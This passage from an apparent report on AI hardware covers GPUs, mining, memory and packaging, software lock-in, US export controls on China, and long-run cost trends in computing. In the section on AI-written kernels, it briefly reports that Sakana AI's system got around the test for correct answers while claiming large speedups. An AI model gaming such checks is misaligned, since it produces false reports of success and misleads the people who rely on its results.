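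Ethereum, another digital currency, shows how much the calculation matters. Its mining method required frequent random access to a large memory, and custom chips had a much smaller advantage over GPUs at this task (Rella, 2023, *Close to the metal*). People therefore kept mining it on GPUs until Ethereum abolished mining in September 2022. Rella cites an estimate that this mining at times made up 35% of consumer demand for GPUs.

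Two months before the Bitcoin network started, its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, correctly predicted that mining would fall to specialists with "server farms of specialized hardware" (Nakamoto 2008, *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*). After a programmer wrote an early GPU miner, Nakamoto told him that GPU clusters would inevitably take all the new coins, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Man Behind Bitcoin Pizza Day Is More Than a Meme*. GPUs did take over from CPUs, but for less than three years. The 2008 forecast was more accurate, perhaps because it didn't name a type of chip.

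Neural networks fall between the two currencies. Matrix multiplication is as easy to wire into a chip as SHA-256, but researchers keep changing the size of the matrices, the precision of the numbers and the steps between multiplications. Nvidia has responded by building matrix multiplication into Tensor Cores and keeping the rest of the GPU programmable.

### Memory stacks and chip packages

AI also came to depend on two components that companies first sold for other purposes. One is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips connected to a processor by thousands of short wires. AMD developed it with the Korean memory maker SK hynix, largely because ordinary graphics memory used too much power. It first appeared in June 2015 in a gaming card, the Radeon R9 Fury X, which had 4 gigabytes of it.

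Nvidia adopted HBM for its data-center GPUs in 2016, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that its desktop cards still use slower, cheaper memory. AMD also returned to the cheaper memory for its gaming cards after 2019. Data centers therefore kept HBM in use after the gaming market that launched it had largely given it up. When SK hynix announced HBM in 2013, it already expected sales to spread from high-end graphics to supercomputers, networks and servers, though it didn't mention AI.

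TSMC developed CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), a packaging method that places several chips side by side on a thin piece of silicon containing the wiring between them. The first customer was the FPGA maker Xilinx. It built its largest FPGA, which began shipping in 2011, from four smaller chips because a single chip of that size would have had too many defects. Chiang Shang-yi, who ran TSMC's research at the time, later recalled that Xilinx ordered only about 50 wafers a month and that colleagues treated the project as a joke.

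Nvidia's P100 of 2016 combined the two components, using CoWoS to connect a GPU to stacks of HBM. AMD's 2015 card had a similar package, but another Taiwanese company, UMC, made the silicon underneath. In 2023 a shortage of CoWoS capacity limited how many AI chips Nvidia could sell. Someone forecasting AI hardware in 2011 would have had little reason to look at how Xilinx packaged its FPGAs.

### What the survivors had in common

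Three things might explain why some of this hardware lasted: a mass market paid for its development, software made it usable, and its work kept changing, so a fixed design couldn't replace it. The ratings below are rough judgments and include the GPU's use in AI for comparison.

| Hardware | Designed for | New use | Mass market? | Usable software? | Changing work? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
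| GPU | Games | Neural networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leads |
| 4004 and successors | Calculators | Control devices, computers | Later | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Cell | Game console | Supercomputers | For one console | Poor | Yes | Dropped |
| Larrabee | Graphics | Supercomputers | No | Mixed | Yes | Dropped |
| FPGA | Small production runs | Data centers | No | Poor | Yes | Lasted in networking |
| GPU | Games | Bitcoin mining | Yes | Yes | No | Displaced |
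| HBM | Graphics cards | AI chips | No | Not needed | Yes | Lasted |
| CoWoS | Large FPGAs | AI chips | No | Not needed | Yes | Lasted |

The best evidence concerns changes in the work the hardware does. Bitcoin and Ethereum miners both used GPUs to make money, and differed mainly in the calculation they ran. Custom chips displaced GPUs from Bitcoin mining in less than three years. Several companies already knew how to make mining chips when Ethereum started in 2015, yet people mined it with GPUs for about seven years, until it abolished mining.

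A mass market seems to help only if it keeps paying for new versions. Sony sold tens of millions of PlayStation 3s, but it chose an AMD chip for the PlayStation 4, so sales of the new console didn't fund a better Cell. The 4004 had no mass market beyond calculators when Intel began selling it more widely, but its new uses created one within a few years. HBM and CoWoS were developed without consumer sales for most of their history, so a mass market isn't necessary for components.

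Software matters mostly for chips that customers program themselves. Intel at first spent more on printing and mailing manuals for its microprocessors than it earned from selling the chips, and Nvidia made a similar investment in CUDA. Microsoft's FPGAs were hard to program, but its own engineers programmed them, so its cloud customers never had to. HBM and CoWoS required no new software from customers, because a program written for a GPU still runs when the manufacturer changes the memory or the package. New components can therefore spread through AI hardware much faster than new types of processor.

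### How much can a few cases show?

These cases are a poor sample because they were chosen for being famous, and hardware usually becomes famous by succeeding or by failing expensively. Many engineers must have tried a chip in a new role, found it too slow and never published anything. The share of successes in the table is therefore almost useless for estimating how often repurposed hardware succeeds.

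It is also easy to find a pattern by chance in so few cases. If a coin toss decided whether each of the six processor cases had some irrelevant trait, the trait would match success or failure perfectly, in one direction or the other, with a probability of 1 in 32. With 20 such traits, the chance of at least one perfect match is 47%. The three conditions are more plausible than random traits, since there are good reasons to expect each to matter, but they don't even fit the cases perfectly.

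The ratings depend on hindsight. In 2008 Gelsinger predicted that Larrabee would beat CUDA, using roughly the software condition. He was right about Cell and that programmers avoid unfamiliar tools, but he misjudged which tools they would find worth learning. The condition is of limited use for forecasting if an expert can apply it at the time and get the wrong answer.

A fairer test would start with a list of candidates drawn up before anyone knew the results. In 2008, for example, someone who wanted to speed up scientific calculations with hardware designed for something else could consider GPUs, Cell, FPGAs and, before long, Larrabee. Each had a large company behind it and a reasonable argument in its favor, but only GPUs still have a major role in supercomputers. A forecaster who expected one of the four to succeed would have been right, but would have needed to know more than their origins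 to pick GPUs.

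## How firmly is AI tied to today's chips?

GPUs lead in AI as well as in supercomputers. They may keep that lead because they are good chips, or because researchers and programmers have arranged so much of their work around GPUs that few would try a better chip. A forecaster needs to know which, because GPUs would stay ahead of a better chip only in the second case.

### How one choice leads to the next

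Ideas that run fast on the chips researchers already have cost less to test, so researchers test them more. The transformer is an example. Earlier translation networks processed the words of a sentence one after another. Each step needed the result of the last, so most of a GPU sat idle. A transformer processes all the words of a training sentence at once, using large matrix multiplications. In 2017 its inventors trained their biggest version in three and a half days on eight Nvidia P100s, and it set a record for translating English into German.

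Chipmakers then design their next chips for the models that succeeded. Nvidia's 2022 H100 has a "Transformer Engine", which switches between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers as a transformer runs. Model designers also adapt to the chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, which computes one of the transformer's main steps in a way that suits how GPUs and TPUs read memory.

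Meanwhile, programmers write and publish fast code for each common operation, and others build on it. Newcomers learn the tools that have the most examples and the fewest bugs, which affects the models they try next. Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, both of Google DeepMind, write in Computer Architecture Today that researchers convert all sorts of problems into chains of matrix multiplications, which lets them use decades of work on chips and compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a particular chip. These are increasing returns to adoption in Arthur's sense, although people are adopting a style of computing as well as a product.

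Now that Nvidia designs its data-center GPUs for AI, some of their other users have lost out. Scientists who simulate weather or molecules rely on the 64-bit hardware that Nvidia introduced in 2008, because small rounding errors add up over millions of steps. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-center GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell. By 2025 AMD's best GPU was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia now offers software that imitates 64-bit multiplication by combining many low-precision multiplications, which helps some scientists but not all.

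### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that this process can hide good ideas for decades. By Hooker's account, researchers had invented backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks, by 1963 and convolutional networks by 1982. Most of the field took deep networks seriously only about 30 years later, largely because CPUs were bad at running them. Software also contributed to the delay. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited rules and logic. People who wanted to build neural networks had to do more of the programming themselves.

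Hardware can't explain the whole delay. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition learned from about 1.2 million labeled photographs, and no such collection existed in the 1980s. A GPU would have helped researchers in 1985, but they would have run short of data.

Hooker's main worry is that specialized chips already make the favored methods cheaper but do little for others. One example is pruning, in which researchers set a network's least useful weights to zero. This saves time only if the chip can skip the zeros. In 2020, Hooker thought the next few generations of chips or their software would probably fix this. Nvidia's Tensor Cores gained the ability to skip zeros that year, but Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that it works only when at least two of every four neighboring weights are zero. Pruning that leaves zeros in irregular places still gains little from it.

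Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also discuss, but don't favor, a less worrying explanation. Matrix multiplication may have won on its merits, because methods that improve with more computing power beat those that don't. If so, concentrating on one kind of chip helps everyone. The history of deep learning fits both explanations, since the winning idea would be fast on the available chips in either case. Telling them apart would require testing a losing idea on hardware that doesn't hold it back.

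### Capsule networks

The best-known candidate for such a test is the capsule network, which Sabour and colleagues introduced in 2017. A unit in an ordinary image-recognition network outputs one number, indicating how strongly it has detected some feature. A capsule outputs several numbers, which can also describe the feature's position, size or tilt. The network repeatedly adjusts how much each capsule contributes to the capsules in the next layer. This requires many small multiplications in unusual arrangements, while the fast code for GPUs and TPUs is written for a few large, standard ones.

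In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019), Google researchers Barham and Isard reported that capsule operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. They tried compilers that search automatically for fast code. After an hour's search, the code for an ordinary convolution was still eight times slower than it should have been. In another test, a compiler took 17 minutes to beat hand-written CUDA code for a single operation, and a whole network contains many. The best approach was to express the capsules through standard operations, even though the chip then had to copy and rearrange about 100 times as much data as the calculation needed.

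Barham and Isard conclude that systems researchers keep speeding up five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore. Their evidence shows that capsules were hard to try, but not that they would have outperformed ordinary networks on hardware better suited to them. Some evidence suggests they wouldn't have. On small color images, where computing power was less of an obstacle, Sabour and colleagues reported a 10.6% error rate for capsules, while the best ordinary networks of the time were below 4%. Those networks had benefited from years of tuning, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

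Some of the speed penalty was also avoidable. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018), at Princeton, made training 2.2 times as fast by automatically generating GPU code for the unusual layers. Researchers outside chip companies can therefore give a promising idea a better trial if they are willing to write the code, though most would try something else first.

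### What breaks when code moves

Hooker worked with four others on a broader measurement. Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, tested three frameworks, which are the libraries that researchers use to write neural networks: TensorFlow and JAX, both from Google, and PyTorch, which came from Facebook. They picked 63 to 65 functions from each, including many of the most used and a random sample of the rest, and ran each function's own tests on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU. This is the share of functions that failed at least one test:

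| Framework | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions did no better, with 46% of PyTorch's 20 most used failing on the TPU. Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both the GPU and the TPU, 81% took more than ten times as long on the TPU. Sorting a list took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. The convolution test, which mostly consists of multiplications, took only 1.5 times as long.

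These numbers probably exaggerate how hard it is to move a real model. A sort that takes 0.16 milliseconds on a GPU must be small, so much of the TPU's time was probably overhead, such as compiling the function before running it. A model that runs for weeks incurs that overhead only once. A function also counted as a failure if only some of its tests failed, which was true of more than half of PyTorch's failures on the TPU. Mince and colleagues tested single functions because they wanted to know about ideas that nobody had yet optimized, and their method makes sense for that question.

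Google designed JAX with TPUs in mind, and 92% of its functions ran faster on them, but nearly all of them worked on the GPU too. How hard it is to switch chips therefore depends heavily on which framework a programmer chose years earlier. In 2023, a laboratory that had started with JAX could move between Nvidia and Google fairly easily, while one that had started with PyTorch would have needed to do a lot of work. The study is old for this field, and it used a 2022 version of PyTorch. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Google was working with Meta to make PyTorch run well on TPUs.

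### A rival with equal chips

If buyers cared only about hardware, AMD should be selling many more GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best data-center GPU that each company released each year. In 2017 Nvidia's was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16-bit arithmetic, mainly because it had Tensor Cores. By 2025 AMD's was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's, with slightly more memory, though it also used 27% more power. Yet Nvidia had over 90% of data-center GPU sales. (This figure leaves out TPUs and other custom chips, so it is higher than the shares of AI computing power given at the start of this report.)

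Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of the difference to CUDA, which they consider more efficient and better supported by other software than AMD's equivalent, ROCm. This is plausible, but they compared peak speeds and left software out of their study, so they are using CUDA to explain what the hardware differences couldn't. Nvidia may also have benefited from selling racks that join 72 GPUs into one fast system before AMD had anything similar, and from reserving much of TSMC's scarce packaging capacity. Peak speed is also a favorable measure for AMD, because Nvidia still led by a factor of seven at 32-bit arithmetic and generally led when each chip used its fastest number format.

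### Who can afford to switch

*Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing*, an essay on the chip industry, estimates that leaving Nvidia takes a leading AI laboratory several years of engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers have to check that training still converges on a good model, that rounding errors don't build up, and that thousands of the new chips work well together. The essay gives no source for the dollar figure, and even if the figure is right, it may not deter a large buyer.

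Lock-in can be strong for most of Nvidia's customers but weak for the few that buy most of the chips. If switching costs $300 million and rival chips are 20% cheaper for the same work, switching pays on any purchase above $1.5 billion. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* estimates that the cloud company CoreWeave spent about $7.5 billion on Nvidia GPUs. A 20% saving on that would be $1.5 billion, five times the cost of switching. A university group that spends $200,000 on chips would save $40,000, which wouldn't pay a programmer for a year.

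The largest buyers get chips from several suppliers. In June 2025 the world's largest AI data center was one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the capacity of about 300,000 H100s according to Epoch AI. It runs on Amazon's own chip, Trainium. Anthropic also rents Google's TPUs, and Epoch AI now lists it as the user of Colossus 1, a data center full of Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI arranged to buy from AMD in October 2025 and, within about a week, announced a deal with Broadcom for custom chips that would draw 10 gigawatts. These are probably not isolated cases, since Nvidia's GPUs make up only 39% of the hardware frontier labs have arranged to buy, according to the JPMorgan figure from the start of this report.

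AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each, in stages as OpenAI bought more chips and AMD's share price rose. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the owner of a technology could pay early adopters to overcome a rival's lead, and AMD's offer is an example. Its size is also evidence of lock-in, since a small inducement apparently wasn't enough.

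Chips do little to tie buyers down, because they don't last long. Kshirsagar puts their useful life at one to three years, though companies spread the cost over five or six. The low end rests partly on a remark by an unnamed Google engineer and seems too pessimistic, since laboratories still use GPUs from 2022. But even five years is short compared with the life of railway track. A laboratory replaces most of its hardware every few years but keeps its programs and its programmers' habits.

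### Compilers and AI-written code

Portable compilers are one of two developments that could make even those programs easier to move. In CUDA, a programmer specifies in detail how an Nvidia GPU should divide the work. In Triton, a language from OpenAI, the programmer describes the calculation on blocks of numbers, and the compiler works out the details for each type of chip. *Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing* reports that Triton has narrowed the performance gap with hand-written code to single-digit percentages, but doesn't name a benchmark.

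OpenCL, an earlier open alternative to CUDA, also let one program run on several companies' chips, but programmers still had to tune the program by hand for each chip, and it ran slower than CUDA on Nvidia's. *Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing* says Triton could fall short in the same way. Unlike OpenCL, though, Triton has the advantage that many people use it without knowing, because PyTorch has been able since 2023 to generate Triton code automatically from ordinary programs.

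The other development is AI that writes kernels, the short programs that carry out a single operation on a chip. Kernels are the part of a model's software most closely fitted to the hardware, and few people write them well. In early 2025 Stanford researchers published KernelBench, 250 tasks in which a model has to replace standard PyTorch code with something faster. On the first attempt, the best models wrote code that was both correct and faster in fewer than 20% of tasks. They did much better when they could run the code and try again. On tasks of medium difficulty, the success rate of DeepSeek's R1 model doubled from 36% to 72%.

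Rewarding speed is risky because a program can be fast by skipping the work. The Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025 that its system had made kernels 10 to 100 times as fast. Outsiders soon found that one of the most impressive kernels was slower than the original, and Sakana admitted that the system had found a way around the test for correct answers. A benchmark of separate kernels also leaves out most of what makes switching chips expensive, such as getting thousands of them to train one model for months.

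Google's AlphaEvolve is better evidence, because Google used the results. In May 2025 the company reported that this system, which combines language models with automatic testing, had sped up one of the kernels used to train its Gemini models by 23%, cutting total training time by 1%. Models have improved greatly since these experiments, so the early success rates are best read as a starting point.

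AI-written code helps Nvidia as well as its rivals. It speeds up CUDA programs too, and models have been trained on far more CUDA than code for other chips. On MultiKernelBench, a 2025 test that covered Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips, models did poorly on the platforms with less published code. But the rivals have more to gain, because Nvidia already has good kernels for nearly everything, while a new chip has few and its maker used to need hundreds of specialists to catch up.

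### China's forced switch

Organizations that switch chips voluntarily can choose when to do it, so their experience is weak evidence of how hard switching would be for everyone else. US export controls on China come closer to an experiment, because they pushed a whole country's laboratories away from the leading chips whether or not the laboratories were ready.

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. The government banned those in 2023, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20. In December 2025 the US agreed to let approved customers buy the stronger H200, with 25% of the sales going to the government.

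The export controls score a chip's computing power by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits each operation uses. Nvidia's B300 can do 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so it scores 56,000. The H20 can do 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 2,370. The H200 scores about 15,800. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore calculate that the best chip available in the US was 23.6 times as powerful as the best Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules, and 3.54 times as powerful once the H200 was allowed. Per dollar, the gap fell from 5.2-fold to 2.6-fold.

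These gaps depend on the B300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. For 8-bit work, the B300 is only about 2.3 times as fast as the H200. The gaps are also between Nvidia chips, so they don't measure how far behind China's own chips are.

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and the gap in speed per chip is even larger. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's output is 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's share is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and the upper end of the interval is only 6%. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the difference in total computing power at roughly 25-fold.

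Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of one of Huawei's largest data centers, a campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated each building's power from the size and number of its cooling units, and used signs such as blurred fan blades and water vapor to judge whether it was running. After inferring from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside, they estimated that the campus had about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, and about the same as the capacity of the largest one in August 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

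### Factories or software?

Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is about 6.6 times as fast on paper. Together these differences account for the 25-fold gap, so almost none of it comes from software. Poor software widens the gap by leaving chips idle. If it halved the speed that Huawei's customers actually get, the gap would grow to about 50-fold, and perfect software would only bring it back to 25-fold.

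The larger gap comes from manufacturing. Export controls keep the most advanced manufacturing machines out of China, so Huawei's supplier, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest GPUs. High-bandwidth memory is even scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even Huawei's best chip of 2025 depended on foreign factories, with processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei appears to have used slower memory in one version of its 2026 chip because it couldn't get enough of the fast kind.

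Software is also an obstacle to switching chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the tools for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable" and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western hardware and that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of its next model.

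In September 2025, DeepSeek published kernels for a new model in both CUDA and TileLang, a portable language, and Huawei supported the model from the first day. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. According to the headline of Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei's chips.

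Running a finished model on different chips is easier than training one on them. Running it needs only the forward calculation, and an error spoils one answer. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results for weeks, and a subtle error can ruin the model. There is also less evidence that training can move to different chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats as an open question whether the delivery company Meituan could plausibly have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, as it claims. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says more cautiously that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs.

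Sales also suggest that software is no longer the main obstacle. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei can't make enough chips for its home market. If bad software were putting off most customers, Huawei would have chips left over. But these customers have few alternatives, so their orders don't show that they would choose Ascend over Nvidia in an open market.

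The experiment has also been leaky, because smugglers brought chips into China and Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia GPUs in other countries. On November 19, 2026, a US rule began to require licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. If officials enforce the rule well, more laboratories will have to train on Chinese chips, and the results from 2027 should be more informative than any so far. Slower progress would still be hard to interpret, because those laboratories will be short of both chips and good software.

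### How much harm has lock-in done?

Nvidia's position looks mostly like what Liebowitz and Margolis call first-degree path dependence, which does little damage. Nvidia's early investment in CUDA has lasting effects, and AMD sells fewer GPUs than expected given the quality of its hardware. But Nvidia's chips are about as good as AMD's, so the main harm to buyers is high prices, and the largest buyers leave Nvidia when prices get high enough.

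Small buyers as a group might be a case of third-degree path dependence, in which people pass up a switch they know would benefit them. No small buyer can justify rewriting its own programs, but together they might gain from software that runs well on any chip. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect someone to profit from organizing such a switch, and Google, Meta, OpenAI and AMD are all trying to do so. The case for third-degree path dependence would be much stronger if good portable software existed and buyers ignored it for years.

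Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend all depend on matrix multiplication, so none of the switches described here tested whether AI could do without it. Even the US government's controls only moved Chinese laboratories from one matrix-multiplication chip to another. Some neglected method might have worked better with the same investment. If so, this is second-degree path dependence, a regrettable choice that nobody could have recognized as a mistake at the time. The capsule networks are weak evidence that such a method existed, and nobody has found a stronger example. A forecaster can reasonably be much more confident that the leading chips of the early 2030s will multiply matrices than that Nvidia will make them.

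## How steady has hardware progress been?

The pace of hardware progress may be easier to forecast than the company or chip type behind it. Computing has kept getting cheaper since the 1940s, as computers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and microchips. If that pattern holds, a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing what will follow the GPU. This is the main argument that hardware progress is predictable, but its strength depends on the period and on what one measures.

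### From clerks to microprocessors

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices. He measured computing power relative to a person with pencil and paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He estimated that the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006.

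Hardly any of this happened before the 1940s. A typical machine of 1900 to 1939 calculated at about a fifth of the cost of doing the work by hand. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, though it can't rule out neighboring years. He gives the later declines as logarithmic rates, on which 69% a year means that the cost halves every year:

| Period | Main devices | Decline in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
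|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Vacuum tubes, transistors | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Transistors, microprocessors | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 61% | 1.1 years |

The move from vacuum tubes to transistors barely shows in these figures, which supports the argument for predictability. But the trend broke in the 1940s just as electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators, so a new kind of device has changed the trend at least once. The other large change, in about 1985, happened without a new kind of device. Nordhaus notes that progress in the three decades before he wrote took place within one basic design, a microprocessor running a stored program.

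The rates also vary more than a chart suggests. Someone in 1985 who extended the average rate since 1945 would have expected computing to get about 38 times cheaper by 1995. By Nordhaus's estimates it got about 1,700 times cheaper, so the forecast would have been off by a factor of 44. That error takes up about a ninth of the height of his price chart, which covers 15 powers of ten.

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tested six long data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. It rejected a constant rate of growth for all six and found that shortening doubling times fit the data better. A century of slow growth followed by one of faster growth would tend to produce that result, so this finding doesn't show that progress is still speeding up.

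### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

The best-known trend in computing is the growth in the number of components on a chip. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, until defects ruin too many of the chips. At any time, some number of components per chip therefore makes each one cheapest. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that this number had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to keep doing so for ten years, from about 64 to 65,000.

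In 1975 Moore revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Nordhaus gives the revised figure as 18 months, a number usually credited to Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was talking about chip performance. Over 30 years, doubling every two years gives a 33,000-fold increase, while doubling every 18 months gives a million-fold increase.

More transistors don't automatically make a computer faster. For about three decades they did, thanks to a relationship that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. A transistor's power use depends on its capacitance $C$ (the charge it stores per volt), its voltage $V$ and the frequency $f$ at which it switches:

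$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

Suppose engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance also falls by a factor of 1.4, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power use therefore falls by half. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip uses the same power but can do 2.8 times as much work.

This stopped working in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without transistors leaking current even when off. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks and speeds up as before, each transistor uses the same power as before, and a chip with twice as many transistors needs twice the power. Chipmakers largely stopped raising clock speeds, contrary to the industry's own forecasts, and put several processor cores on each chip instead.

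Transistor counts kept growing, but the extra transistors now helped mainly with work that a chip can do in parallel, which suited GPUs much better than CPUs. CPUs improved by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, according to the price statistics that Thompson and Spanuth used. Coyle and Hampton (2023) also took new types of chip and cloud computing into account in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. They found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly in those years and that the decline slowed only in the mid-2010s. Progress over this period can therefore look slow or normal, depending on which hardware one counts.

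### Growth rates for AI chips

For AI chips, the most detailed measurements come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, whose data cover 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted a constant growth rate to each specification, first for all the GPUs and then for only the best GPU of each year. These are the doubling times in years:

| Specification | All GPUs | Best GPU of each year |
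|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| 32-bit speed | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 64-bit speed | 2.05 or 3.79 | 2.0 |
| Memory size | 3.29 | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 2.68 |
| Launch price | 5.03 | 3.39 |
| Power use | 15 | 8.45 |

64-bit speed has two figures, one for GPUs with many 64-bit units and one for GPUs with few. The speeds are theoretical peaks, and the prices cover only two thirds of the GPUs because Nvidia rarely publishes prices.

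By this measure progress has been quite smooth. The growth curve for the best GPUs explains 98% of the variation in 16-bit speed (on a logarithmic scale). The typical GPU was about 1.5 times faster or slower than the curve predicts, which is less than a year of progress at the measured rate of 69% a year. That rate is only slightly below the one for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked. However, GPUs had to use more power and cost more to achieve it. The best GPU of 2007 used 171 watts, and the best of 2025 used 1,100.

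### Why the estimates differ

Other measurements of the same industry give different rates. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts the growth of 16-bit speed at 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues get 62% for all the GPUs they studied. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 22-fold increase and the second a 124-fold increase.

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Rahman's estimate comes from Epoch AI, whose data include chips from many makers and count rarely used chips as much as popular ones. Epoch AI also treats Tensor Cores as a separate improvement on top of the trend, while Del Sozzo and colleagues include them in it. Both choices are valid, since the lower rate describes how fast a given kind of circuit improves and the higher one describes the improvement that buyers of Nvidia's chips got.

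Estimates of price-performance differ for similar reasons. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* covers 2006 to 2021, Del Sozzo and colleagues cover 2007 to 2025, and Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 2023 to 2025:

| Chips counted | Measure of speed | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| 26 of these that AI researchers used | 32-bit | 2.1 years |
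| Best value in each month, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 3.0 years |
| 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| The same 68 GPUs | 16-bit | 2.0 years |
| 24 AI chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Operations times bits | 1.7 years |

A dollar buys about 10 times as much computing after a decade at the slowest of these rates, and about 60 times as much at the fastest. Epoch AI suspects that the GPUs used in AI research improved faster than others partly because laboratories spent more and moved up to better models, not only because the hardware itself got better. It considers 2.5 years the most reliable figure for that period. The 2.1-year estimate is also imprecise, with a range of 1.5 to 3.1 years.

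The fastest estimate in the table, growth of 49% a year, is also the most recent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still listed it as the current rate in November 2026. The complaint about rarely used chips doesn't apply to it, because each chip is weighted by how much buyers spent on it. But the estimate rests on only 12 quarters, and growth was far from steady. Price-performance rose just 6% a year until mid-2024, so a trend fitted then would have predicted little growth, but it roughly doubled within the next year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

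The measured growth rate settles near the trend only over several generations. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which also works out to 49% a year. Over one or two years, the result depends mostly on when a new generation goes on sale.

### Gains that can happen only once

Part of the growth in 16-bit speed came from changes that Nvidia can't repeat. Its best data-center GPU went from 0.35 trillion FLOP/s in 2007 to 2,250 trillion in 2025, a 6,400-fold increase. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute roughly a factor of ten to the introduction of 16-bit hardware in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017 together. Without that factor, growth would have averaged 43% a year instead of 63%, which is much closer to Rahman's estimate. GPUs released before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the series uses their 32-bit speed instead.

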